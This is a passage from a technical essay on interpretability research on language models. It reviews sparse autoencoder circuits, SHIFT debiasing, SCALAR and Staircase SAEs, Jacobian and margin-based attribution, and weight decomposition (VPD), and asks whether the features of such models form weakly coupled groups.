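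Yet keeping 200 neurons with all the connections among them, at most 19,900, worked almost perfectly. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the edge scores came from single sentences rather than pairs. Still, ranking edges one at a time seems to be an inefficient way to find a small set that works. One likely reason is that a neuron needs many of its weak inputs together, even though it could do without any single one.

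### What a small circuit leaves in place

Holding a node at its average leaves some of its effect in place. All the sentences in one test have the same form, and Marks and colleagues take a separate average for each position in the sentence. A feature that is equally active in every example, such as one that marks the start of a relative clause, therefore keeps its usual value even when it is outside the circuit, and the circuit only has to account for what varies between the examples.

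The test therefore shows only that the circuit still works when all other features take typical values. Testing the criterion for weak coupling proposed earlier would require replacing the averages with activations from unrelated sentences.

The size of the circuit also depends on the search method. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports that training an on-off switch for each feature, to learn which features to keep, finds circuits that are smaller and explain the behaviour better than those found by thresholding integrated gradients.

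Circuits for different tasks use partly different features. In Pythia-70m, the circuit for relative clauses shares more than 85% of its features with the one for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars"), but fewer with the circuits for simpler sentences. Marks and colleagues also sorted ordinary text into clusters of similar predictions and automatically computed thousands of circuits for them. Each cluster's circuit can be small even if the overall graph is dense, because different circuits can use different edges.

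One of these circuits looks somewhat like two weakly coupled groups. To predict "to" before a verb, Pythia-70m uses one set of features for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for objects that come between such a word and "to", as in "They asked us to". Marks and colleagues observe that both sets influence the last layer without fully intersecting. They do not measure how strongly the two sets affect each other. They also used a lower edge threshold for this circuit than for the others.

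### SHIFT: removing what a classifier should not use

Marks and colleagues also used circuits to change what a classifier relies on. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on this biased data.
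2. Have a person look at each feature and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the final linear classifier on the same biased data.

The person judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in Pythia-70m and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy at guessing gender should fall to chance, which is 50%.

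| Classifier | Pythia-70m: profession | Pythia-70m: gender | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Same number of random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

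SHIFT with retraining matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without requiring such data. This is the best evidence in the paper that the features are useful, because the result doesn't depend on the score used to select them.

Removing the gender features also gives some information about coupling. The retraining changed only the final linear classifier, so enough information about profession must have remained in the model after the removal. In Gemma-2-2B, profession accuracy was only 76% before retraining, so the removal had side effects. But choosing between two professions is a coarse test, because a classifier can reach 95% even if many of the remaining features have changed, as long as some direction still separates professors from nurses.

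### SCALAR: cutting edges on ordinary text

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, rank the edges between two SAEs over a whole body of text instead of for one task. The score for a pair of SAEs takes four steps:

1. **Score the edges.** Integrated gradients estimate how much each upstream feature contributes to each downstream one, compared with an upstream activation of zero. The edge's score is the root mean square of this contribution over 576 samples, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel.
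2. **Keep the top *n*.** For each downstream feature, set to zero all upstream features without a surviving edge to it, decode the rest, run the part of the model between the two SAEs, and encode the result. Keep the value of that one downstream feature, and repeat for the others.
3. **Measure the change in output.** Compare the predictions of the original model with those of the pruned version by KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Repeat for many values of *n* to get a curve.
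4. **Take the area under the curve.** This area is the absolute score. The relative score divides it by the number of possible edges. Lower is better for both.

Most experiments use a very small four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Its stream has 64 dimensions, and a standard SAE has 512 features, so a pair of SAEs has 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible edges.

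The absolute score depends on both how many edges the pair needs and how well the SAEs reconstruct the model's activations. Suppose two pairs each have 100 possible edges. In pair A, the divergence falls in a straight line from 1 with no edges to 0.1 with 20 edges, then stays at 0.1 because the reconstruction is imperfect. The area under the curve is 11 + 8 = 19. In pair B, the divergence falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 40 edges, for an area of 20. Pair A needs half as many edges, but its score is only slightly better.

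The area also depends heavily on large values of *n*. Half the width of the curve lies above 131,072 edges, far more than anyone could read.

### Staircase SAEs

SAEs trained separately on each layer can represent the same content with different features. For example, one feature may split into several in the next layer, each of which then needs an edge from the original. Fillingham and colleagues suspected that many edges arise this way and designed Staircase SAEs to avoid them.

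All layers share one large dictionary. The SAE at the first position uses the first 512 features, the SAE at the second uses the first 1,024, and so on. Each position has its own biases, which can switch off earlier features that are not useful there. Because the layers share their weights, this adds only about 1.5% to the number of parameters. At any given layer, 55% to 75% of the active features come from earlier parts of the dictionary.

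With a shared dictionary, many features keep their identity from layer to layer, as the variables do in Ando and Simon's theorems, so a group of features could keep its identity too. However, every layer adds 512 new features, which do not yet belong to any group.

### What the scores add up to

Fillingham and colleagues compare both designs with ordinary TopK SAEs. They report that Jacobian SAEs improve the total score across the MLPs by 8.54%. For Staircase SAEs, they report relative improvements of 59.67% across the MLP with its skip connection and 63.15% across whole transformer layers.

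These totals contain an error of units. The paper lists the scores of the first two layers in tens of thousands and those of the last two in hundreds of thousands. The published percentages come out exactly if one adds the printed numbers without converting them. Converting them first changes the totals considerably:

| Comparison with TopK SAEs | Published total | Total in a single unit |
|---|---|---|
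| Jacobian SAEs, MLP alone | 8.5% better | 1.1% better |
| Staircase SAEs, MLP with skip connection, absolute | 19.2% better | 3.1% better |
| The same, relative | 59.7% better | 51.7% better |
| Staircase SAEs, whole transformer layer, absolute | 29.5% worse | 63.8% worse |
| The same, relative | 63.2% better | 72.0% better |

The relative gains of Staircase SAEs mostly come from their larger dictionaries. Across the MLP with its skip connection, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible edges as a TopK pair. The area is divided by the number of possible edges, so the Staircase pair would gain 50% even if its area were the same. Across whole transformer layers, it has 2, 6, 12 and 20 times as many possible edges, from the first layer to the last. All the curves also stop at 262,144 edges, so a Staircase pair's edges beyond that point add nothing to the area but still count in the division.

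The absolute score compares the designs when the same number of edges remain, which is more relevant to someone reading a graph. By this measure, Staircase SAEs do about as well as TopK SAEs across the MLP and clearly worse across whole layers.

The pattern was the same in three layers of GPT-2 small, where the relative score improved by 38.7% but the absolute score worsened by 22.6%. These totals have consistent units, but they come from three prompts and at most a million of some 600 million possible edges. The test did not include Jacobian SAEs. In a blind comparison of 1,000 Staircase features and 1,000 TopK features, human judges had no preference, so sharing a dictionary did not make features harder to understand.

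### Why a penalized Jacobian leaves edges that matter

The small total gain of Jacobian SAEs hides large differences between layers. They beat TopK SAEs in the second and third layers, by 24.5% and 9.6%, and lost in the first and fourth. An appendix helps to explain this by measuring the divergence from the output of the same SAEs with all edges in place, rather than from the original model. This removes most of the influence of reconstruction error. The table gives both scores, in thousands, with the penalty weight λ that was best for the first of them:

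| Layer | TopK, against the original model | Jacobian SAE, against the original model | TopK, against its uncut version | Jacobian SAE, against its uncut version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Second | 55.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 22.0 |
| Third | 157 | 142 | 103 | 71 |
| Fourth | 135 | 154 | 39 | 67 |

In the second and third layers, the penalty made edges considerably easier to remove, but poorer reconstruction offset part of the gain. In the fourth layer, edges became harder to remove. The first layer contributes almost nothing to the totals, and its pruned TopK version is, oddly, closer to the original model than to its own unpruned version.

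Fillingham and colleagues doubt that they found the best settings. They tried twelve values of λ between 0.001 and 0.01. In the first layer, even the smallest made the score more than seven times worse, so the best value may be lower. In the fourth, larger values mostly made the score worse, and the researchers suggest that the layer may not suit the method. Poor tuning might therefore explain the first layer's result, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the fourth's. The researchers also chose λ for each layer using the same score that they report, which favours Jacobian SAEs.

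Results with a stronger penalty show that the second measure can easily mislead. In the third layer, raising λ to 0.01 lowered the score against the uncut version from 103 thousand to 9.5 thousand, but raised the score against the original model from 157 thousand to 403 thousand. The edges had become almost irrelevant, but the SAEs no longer described the model well. If every downstream feature shrank to zero, cutting edges would have no effect and the score against the uncut version would be perfect. The shrinkage of downstream features discussed earlier would lower this score in the same way.

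Even with perfect tuning and reconstruction, the two methods would not agree completely, because they weight edges differently. A Jacobian SAE's penalty depends only on the derivative, while the effect of cutting an edge also depends on how active the upstream feature is and how much the output depends on the downstream one. Cutting also sets the upstream feature to zero, which can switch neurons on or off.

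When several edges are removed together, their effects on the model's output combine, and for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the combined shift. If 100 removed edges each shift the output by the same small amount, the divergence is 10,000 times that of a single edge when the shifts all point in the same direction, and about 100 times when they point in unrelated directions. Ranking edges individually doesn't distinguish these cases, but the degree of coupling limits the total influence, which in turn bounds the worst case.

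Training Jacobian SAEs on the path that includes the skip connection might bring the two methods closer together. Fillingham and colleagues derive the Jacobian for this case,

J = W_enc · (I + W₂ · D · W₁ · H) · W_dec,

where I is the skip connection and H is a diagonal matrix of slopes for the normalization step. H is diagonal because they replaced the model's usual normalization with a function that acts on each number separately. With the usual kind, the calculation would be too expensive to repeat throughout training. They report scores for Jacobian SAEs only across the MLP alone, so it remains open whether the penalty works better with the skip connection included.

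### Edges that hold a group together

A good SCALAR score is not evidence of weakly coupled groups. Of the three invented Jacobians in the first section, the ring and the two rooms each have eight strong entries. If all features are equally active and equally important for the output, both curves fall almost to zero once those eight edges are in place. The ring and the two rooms therefore get nearly the same score, although only the two rooms have weakly coupled groups. The curve for the haze, whose 16 entries are all equal, keeps falling until the last edge is in place.

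A weakly coupled system can score badly. Fillingham and colleagues give the example of a circuit, found by Marks and colleagues, in which several features for plural nouns interact densely across layers. Such a circuit would score badly, and Fillingham and colleagues would prefer to merge the features into a few shared ones. Simon allows dense connections like these as long as they stay within one group.

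The cutting procedure could be adapted slightly to test for groups. One would choose a grouping, cut all the edges between groups at once, and compare the damage with that from random groupings of the same sizes. Cutting the edges between the two rooms would hardly change the output, but cutting the ring into groups would do clear damage, whichever grouping one chose.

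## Whether a derivative predicts the effect of a large change

A Jacobian entry describes the effect of a small change in a feature, but cutting an edge sets the feature to zero, which is a large change. If the downstream feature responds linearly, the derivative gives the effect of a change of any size. Experiments on how well derivatives predict large changes seem to contradict each other. Predictions were almost perfect in one set of experiments, but in another, the usual prediction from derivatives was off by about three quarters of the true change when a single feature was removed.

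### One feature against one feature

Farnik and colleagues tested pairs of features across an MLP. On ordinary text, they picked an active upstream feature and an active downstream feature at random. They then varied the upstream activation while holding the other upstream features fixed, and recorded the downstream activation.

The largest test reduced the upstream activation by 1, which is 40% of the median activation (2.5). If the function is linear, the downstream activation changes by exactly the size of the Jacobian entry. The measured change nearly matched that size for 97.7% of 10 million pairs at layer 15 of Pythia-410m.

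They also sorted 10,000 functions by shape, over a range from 0 to at least 5:

- 88% were linear.
- 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other, usually with a jump between them.
- 2% were neither, though most of these were still close to straight.

The linear share was noticeably higher than with ordinary SAEs, so the Jacobian penalty seems to make the MLP more linear in terms of the learned features. Smaller derivatives could explain part of the difference, since a downstream feature that barely changes is less likely to reach a threshold.

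At layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the derivative matched the effect of the large change for 97.5% of pairs. In another 2.1%, the derivative was near zero but the downstream feature changed a lot. In these pairs, the upstream activation was typically close to a jump, and subtracting 1 from it sent the downstream feature to zero. The remaining 0.4% were scattered outliers.

Such a jump can only come from the downstream TopK, when a feature falls out of its top 32. The MLP can't cause one because Pythia's neurons use a smooth activation function, and the upstream TopK can't because its input has only 32 active features and it keeps them all.

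The 97.7% also includes many pairs with almost no connection. The median derivative in this layer is about 0.0007, and the strongest are about 0.4. On that scale, a predicted change of 0.0007 and an actual change of 0.002 look the same, although the actual change is almost three times the predicted one.

### Features near the cutoff

Li (2026) studied these jumps directly in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. The experiments use pairs of SAEs on the residual stream, one before and one after a transformer layer, so the computation between them includes attention and the skip connection as well as the MLP. At each of 512 tokens, Li removed each active upstream feature one at a time and recorded all downstream activations at the same token.

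On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, removing one feature changed which downstream features were active in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the feature by 10% changed which were active in 19% to 25% of cases. When the active set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

The cause is that feature scores are crowded near the TopK cutoff. The encoder gives every feature a score, and in the main pair TopK keeps the highest 16 of 32,768. The cutoff is the lowest score it keeps. The best feature below the cutoff typically misses it by only 0.008 to 0.018, so a small change can raise it above. Its activation then jumps from zero to about the cutoff. The activations of features that entered or left the kept set typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as their scores did.

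Li calls a feature's distance from a change of state its margin. If *p*ⱼ is the score of feature *j*, and θₖ and θₖ₊₁ are the *k*th and (*k*+1)th largest scores, the margin is

*p*ⱼ − max(θₖ₊₁, 0) for an active feature, and *p*ⱼ − max(θₖ, 0) for an inactive one.

The zeros appear because TopK never keeps a negative score here.

### Selecting again

Li compares two predictions, both starting from the derivative of every downstream score with respect to the changed feature. The "standard graph", which follows the usual practice for attribution graphs, adds the predicted changes to the features that were already active and leaves the rest at zero. The "margin graph" adds the predicted changes to all the scores and applies TopK again.

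An invented example with *k* = 2 shows the difference:

| Feature | Score before | Margin | Predicted change | Activation after, standard graph | Activation after, margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| C | 1.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the score predictions are exactly right, the true changes in activation are −0.1, −1.5, +1.5 and 0, and the margin graph predicts all four correctly. The standard graph's relative error (the length of its error vector divided by the length of the true change) is 0.93, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

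**Theorem 1** generalizes the example. Let *x* be the stream vector, *v* the change made to it, *f* the layer and J the layer's Jacobian at *x*. If the layer is linear along the change, so that *f*(*x* + *tv*) = *f*(*x*) + *t*J*v* for every *t* from 0 to 1, the margin graph is exact (barring ties). This is because the encoder is linear before the TopK step, so the predicted scores equal the true scores, and applying TopK to them gives the true activations.

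In this linear case, the standard graph still misses every feature that enters. If the entering features make up a share *s* of the squared change, the graph's relative error is at least √*s*. On the public pairs, *s* averaged 33% to 39%. A share of one third means an error of at least 0.58, so the standard graph can have a large error even if the network is linear.

**Theorem 2** covers layers that are not linear. Suppose the Jacobian at *x* + *tv* differs from the one at *x* by at most L*t*‖*v*‖. Adding up these differences along the path shows that the error in the predicted score of feature *j* is at most

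εⱼ = ‖*e*ⱼ‖ L ‖*v*‖² / 2,

where *e*ⱼ is the feature's encoder row. Halving the intervention therefore divides the bound by four. A feature is certain to end up in its predicted state if its predicted margin is larger than εⱼ plus the largest such bound on the other side of the cutoff.

Li estimated L from three points on each path, so the check is empirical. For changes to single features, it accepted 59% to 87% of the predicted states, and none of the 668 million accepted states was wrong. Most of the accepted states were easy cases far below the cutoff. Among features predicted to be active, the check accepted only 32% to 57%.

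The margin graph was much more accurate than the standard graph on real SAEs:

| SAE pair | Standard graph: feature removed | Standard graph: feature halved | Standard graph: feature cut by 10% | Margin graph: feature removed | Margin graph: feature halved | Margin graph: feature cut by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.702 | 0.017 | 0.121 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
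| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.018 | 0.128 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

These are median relative errors. An accurate prediction has to move the cutoff as well as track the inactive features, because one feature usually becomes active only when another becomes inactive. A control that tracked the inactive features but kept the old cutoff had an error of 0.516 on the first pair across all three sizes of change, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

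The ReLU SAEs had far smaller errors because a ReLU feature grows gradually from zero. Removing an upstream feature switched at least one ReLU feature on or off in 69% of cases, but the features that switched made up only 5% of the squared change. The ReLU and TopK SAEs differ in training data and software, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the activation function, though ReLU is continuous regardless of those differences.

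The margin graph is more useful as an explanation than as a way to save time. On a data-centre GPU, using the graph to predict the effects of 48 interventions took 10.3 milliseconds, while rerunning the layer took 2.9 milliseconds and gave the exact answer.

### Why both results can be right

The two studies' results are much closer than they look from the headline figures. In the Jacobian SAE test, the derivative failed for 2.3% of active pairs, or an average of about 0.7 of the 32 active downstream features per upstream change. In SAEs that Li trained with the same number of active features, about 1.5 downstream features (4.6% of the 32) left the active set per intervention, averaged over the three sizes of change. A failure rate of a few percent per pair is enough to change the active set in most interventions.

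These few failures then dominate the error measured over the whole vector. Suppose 31 active downstream features each fall by 0.01, exactly as predicted. The 32nd, at 0.5, is also predicted to fall by 0.01, but it drops out and a new feature enters at 0.5. The prediction is right for 31 of 32 pairs, or 97%, but its relative error on the whole vector is 0.99.

The test of active pairs also leaves out the new feature entirely, because a feature that was inactive has no entry in the Jacobian.

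The network itself behaves almost linearly in both studies when one feature changes, even though one covers an MLP and the other a whole layer. The margin graph's low errors are evidence for this, since by Theorem 1 all its error comes from the layer's curvature. Two further experiments avoid a second cutoff and agree:

- *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes 36,000 tests of the strongest edges in graphs of conversations, which measured the downstream feature before its threshold. The predicted sign was right almost every time, though the correlation between predicted and actual sizes fell in longer conversations.
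- In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), 303 removals of single features from Pythia-410M gave a correlation of 0.987 between the size of the effect estimated from derivatives and the size of the measured effect on the output.

So most of the failure comes from the SAE's selection rule. This matters for Jacobian SAEs because their penalty covers only connections between active features. An upstream feature can strongly affect a downstream feature just below the cutoff without adding to the penalty. Predicting the effect of changing the upstream feature also requires the Jacobian rows for these inactive downstream features, and nothing in training makes those rows sparse.

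Chance in training also partly determines which features fall just below the cutoff. Li tried to rebuild one SAE's Jacobian from that of another SAE trained from a different random starting point, writing each feature of the first as a combination of features of the second. This recovered 85% of the squared size of the first SAE's Jacobian between active features when all the second SAE's features were used, but only 47% when the inactive ones were left out. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference.

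Near ties at the TopK cutoff violate the criterion for weak coupling proposed earlier, and these results suggest that such ties are normal. It would be better to apply the criterion to the scores before TopK selection, or to use ReLU features instead.

### Many features and many layers

Weak coupling has to hold when everything outside a group changes, so changing one feature at a time is an easier test. In Li's own SAEs, the margin graph's median error was 0.050 when one feature was removed, 0.287 for two and 0.458 for sixteen. On the main public pair, where sixteen features make up the whole active set, the median error for removing all sixteen was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631.

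These last two margin-graph errors fell to 0.004 and 0.124 when derivatives were averaged over five points along the path, as in integrated gradients, and the selection was repeated. The larger changes can therefore still be predicted, but not from a Jacobian at a single point. Theorem 2 helps little with large changes. In one of the trained SAE pairs, it could settle 23% of feature states with two features removed, but only about one in 80,000 with eight.

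Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the stream vector at an early layer of six language models and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect, but larger ones had a substantial effect. These "activation plateaus" are more pronounced when more layers separate the rotation from the measurement. On a plateau, the derivative is close to zero, so it does little to predict the effect of a large change.

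If plateaus mean that later layers erase small disturbances, weak influences from other groups may fade with depth instead of adding up as in the worst-case bound derived earlier. But a test that uses only small changes would miss a strong influence that appears only when another group takes values from a very different input.

Whether a change is erased also seems to depend on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a change along one candidate feature stopped being erased at a smaller size than a change along an even mixture of two. From their typical fit, I calculate that the change along the mixture has to be about 5% larger if the two features are equally sensitive.

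### The residual moves too

An SAE splits the stream vector into a decoded part and a reconstruction residual, the part its features leave out. When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the decoded part jumps. If the stream vector hardly changes, the residual must jump in the opposite direction.

In the example above, B leaves and C enters at about 1.5. If their decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the decoded part moves by about 2.1 (1.5 times √2), however small the change in the stream is. Li proves more generally that the jump is at least the cutoff times the distance between the two decoder directions, minus a term proportional to the largest change in any score.

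On the public TopK pairs, the decoded change from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole change in the stream. For the ReLU pair, it was 0.045 times as long.

Predicting features more accurately can therefore make predictions of the model's behaviour worse. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with prompts that put a noun of the other number between the subject and the verb. The measure was the model's preference for the right verb form, in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Li put the predicted features into the model at layer 4, kept the old residual, and compared the resulting change in preference with the true one:

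| What went into the model, with the old residual | Mean error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's features | 0.146 |
| Standard graph's features plus random entering ones | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact features | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's features | 0.285 |

Even the exact features predicted the effect less accurately than assuming no effect. With the updated residual, they reproduced the true effect, so the old residual caused the error. The standard graph probably did best because it makes no jumps that the residual would have to cancel. The test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs. Li planned a second task, in which the model repeats an earlier sequence, but left it out because the model performed too poorly.

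The usual measures of a residual do not detect this problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers call several quantities "dark matter", including the share of variance an SAE leaves unexplained and the share of attribution that passes through error nodes. Neither measures how the residual responds to an intervention. The SAE at layer 4 leaves only 14.8% of the variance unexplained, yet its residual responds strongly enough to spoil the prediction.

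### Multiplying sparse Jacobians

To follow influence through two layers, one might multiply their feature Jacobians. Li tried this kind of chain on layers 3, 4 and 5 of Pythia-70M, predicting the features at layer 5 from a change at layer 3:

| What passes through the middle layer | Median relative error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Decoded features, standard graph | 0.884 |
| Decoded features, margin graph | 0.999 |
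| Decoded features, exact | 0.996 |
| Predicted change in the residual stream | 0.053 |
| Exact change in the residual stream | 0.029 |

Passing on decoded features was little or no better than predicting no change, even when the middle features were exact. The derivatives worked well across both layers as long as the calculation stayed in the residual stream until features were selected at the end.

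The algebra shows where the chain breaks. Let J₁ and J₂ be the Jacobians of the two layers in the stream. The true derivative of the final scores with respect to the first features is

W_enc,3 · J₂ · J₁ · W_dec,1.

Multiplying the two feature Jacobians gives

W_enc,3 · J₂ · (W_dec,2 · W_enc,2) · J₁ · W_dec,1,

with the middle SAE restricted to its active features. The two agree only if the product in brackets leaves the change in the stream intact. In Pythia-70M, the stream has 512 dimensions and the middle SAE has 16 active features, so the product can pass on at most 16 independent directions. The SAE may reconstruct the stream vector well and still lose most of a change to it.

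This limits what one can conclude from a sparse Jacobian at every layer. The product of the feature Jacobians may be sparse, but it leaves out the influence that passes through the residuals. The product of the stream Jacobians includes this influence but is not guaranteed to be sparse between features.

One possible remedy is to change what the SAEs learn. *ReSAE* (2026) proposes fitting a linear map from each chosen layer to the next and training the next layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict. This is meant to let interventions at several layers combine without compounding errors. Because the map acts on the whole stream vector, it might also carry the earlier SAE's residual forward.

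Without such a route, anyone claiming that groups are weakly coupled has to count the residual as an additional source of influence at every layer. On the public TopK pairs, the whole decoded change was typically 1.41 to 1.82 times as long as the change in the stream, and the cosine between the two was 0.27 to 0.50. With a ratio of 1.6 and a cosine of 0.4, for example, the residual's change is about 1.5 times as long as the stream's. An explanation without the residual could hardly establish that coupling between groups is 1% per layer.

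## Whether trained language models contain weakly interacting groups

Even exact derivatives would not show whether a model's features fall into groups. The Local Interaction Basis gave no evidence of modules in language models, and most later experiments measured how many connections a model needs rather than where those connections are. The most direct evidence on groups comes from a method that divides a model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and made a first attempt to measure which of the resulting pieces interact.

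### Dividing the weights

The method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and a small remainder Δ:

W = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each subcomponent reads its input *x* along one direction, *v*, and writes its output along another, *u*. Its activation is *v* · *x*. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance *g* on each token. An importance of 0 means removing the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged, and 1 means it must be kept.

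Training rewards low importances and checks them by multiplying each subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, with *r* between 0 and 1.

A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from none to full. Training draws some values of *r* at random and chooses others with an adversarial optimizer, which searches for the most damaging combination. It also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

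The unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination, because a test that only removes them all at once is too easy to pass. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training text, call each set important only on its own text, and reproduce every output without learning anything about the model.

About 10,000 subcomponents were in use across the model's 24 matrices, and 205 of them (2%) were important on an average token. Keeping only the important ones raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

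Every choice of strengths gives a set of weights that the original architecture could have had, so VPD adds no new routes between layers, such as those that let a cross-layer transcoder skip a step. VPD also reconstructed the model's predictions better than transcoders did at equal sparsity, measured three ways. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders trained on each layer's output. VPD's advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched, although the transcoders overfitted whichever objective they trained on.

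When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used all the features in a dictionary of almost any size. This difference is more useful for finding groups, because groups of transcoder features could change with the size of the dictionary.

### What the adversary can do

The adversarial test comes closer to testing weak coupling than a test of single edges does, because it changes thousands of subcomponents at once and searches for the worst case. The model passes only when the search is short. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the last two results are much worse than that.

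Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition considerably more robust, but they argue that complete robustness is not desirable, because an adversary can exploit random noise in circuits that the model is not using. Suppose that 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each shift an output score by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing 5,000 at random typically changes the score by less than 0.1, but removing the 5,000 that push it up lowers it by 5. The degree of coupling limits this worst-case change, so someone who cares only about typical inputs could accept a much weaker limit.

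Passing the test would still not establish weak coupling under the criterion proposed earlier. The adversary can only weaken a subcomponent, not give it a value from an unrelated input. The test also measures only the final output, so a group could change internally and still pass.

### Where subcomponents interact

An MLP's first matrix outputs the sum of its subcomponents' contributions, which interact only when the neurons apply their nonlinear function to that sum. In principle, every output could depend on every combination of contributions.

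Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect unrelated circuits to interact only weakly. Suppose one MLP both looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and adds months of the year. If these two circuits affected each other at the neurons, each could corrupt the other's result, so training should keep them from interacting. Subcomponents of the same circuit, such as those for closing brackets, could still interact strongly. The researchers also speculate that widespread interaction would make it hard to remove so many subcomponents safely.

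The argument is plausible for circuits that run at the same time, but training does not penalize interference between circuits that no training text activates together. Such circuits could share neurons, and would then interfere if an unusual input activated both.

To measure interactions, the researchers calculate

*I*(*c*, *c*′) = [Σᵢ |*u*ᵢ(*c*)| |*u*ᵢ(*c*′)| / Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*c*)²] · [Σₜ |*s*ₜ(*c*)| |*s*ₜ(*c*′)| / Σₜ *s*ₜ(*c*)²].

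The index *i* runs over neurons and *t* over tokens. *u*ᵢ(*c*) is the weight from subcomponent *c* to neuron *i*, and *s*ₜ(*c*) is the subcomponent's importance times its activation. The first factor measures how much *c* and *c*′ write to the same neurons, and the second measures how much they are active on the same tokens. Both factors are 1 when *c*′ = *c*, so the entries in row *c* give other subcomponents' contributions relative to *c*'s own.

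This formula requires the activation to be *v* · *x*. Elsewhere, the paper multiplies activations by the length of *u*. Using that version here would make the result depend on the arbitrary split of a subcomponent's size between *u* and *v*.

A small invented example shows what the matrix looks like. Subcomponents A, B and K each write with weight 1 to two of three neurons, and each pair shares one neuron. Over 1,000 tokens, A and B each have an activation of 2 on ten tokens, but they are both active on only one. K has an activation of 4 on every token. Each subcomponent has an importance of 1 whenever it is active.

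| Row | Column A | Column B | Column K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| K | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1 |

A and B barely interact, but K affects each of them as much as their own contribution does. They hardly affect K because they are rarely active. In a larger matrix, K would appear as a vertical stripe.

### Blocks and stripes

Before plotting the matrices, Bushnaq and colleagues sorted the subcomponents into clusters found by a separate algorithm. In the first MLP, most entries were much smaller than 1. Many of the large entries linked subcomponents in the same cluster and so lay in blocks along the diagonal. Many other large entries formed vertical and horizontal stripes, produced by a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others.

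Layer 1, the second of the four layers, had particularly many interactions. The researchers suspect that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological". It also has only 848 subcomponents in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers. Its dense interactions may therefore come from the decomposition rather than the model.

The blocks are weak evidence for Simon's theory, even though they look like what it would predict. The clustering algorithm groups subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens, and the second factor in the formula is large for pairs that do. Some block structure would therefore appear even if subcomponents wrote to neurons at random.

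The first factor may do little to separate related from unrelated pairs. It is about 0.64 (2/π) for two subcomponents with unrelated, normally distributed weights of the same overall size, and it is small only when subcomponents concentrate on different neurons. The many small entries could therefore mostly reflect how rarely specialized subcomponents are active together. Plotting the two factors separately would test this. So would shuffling the neuron weights among subcomponents while keeping their activations, which is a narrower control than the random networks used for Jacobian SAEs.

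Two contributions to the same neuron also don't necessarily interact. If the neuron is far into the range where its function is linear, they just add up. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure "crude and imprecise" and point out that it does not show how much an interaction affects the model's output.

Finally, the plots show individual Jacobian entries, but weak coupling depends on their total. A better test would compare each row's total outside its cluster with the same total for random clusters of the same sizes.

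### Attribution graphs are not enough

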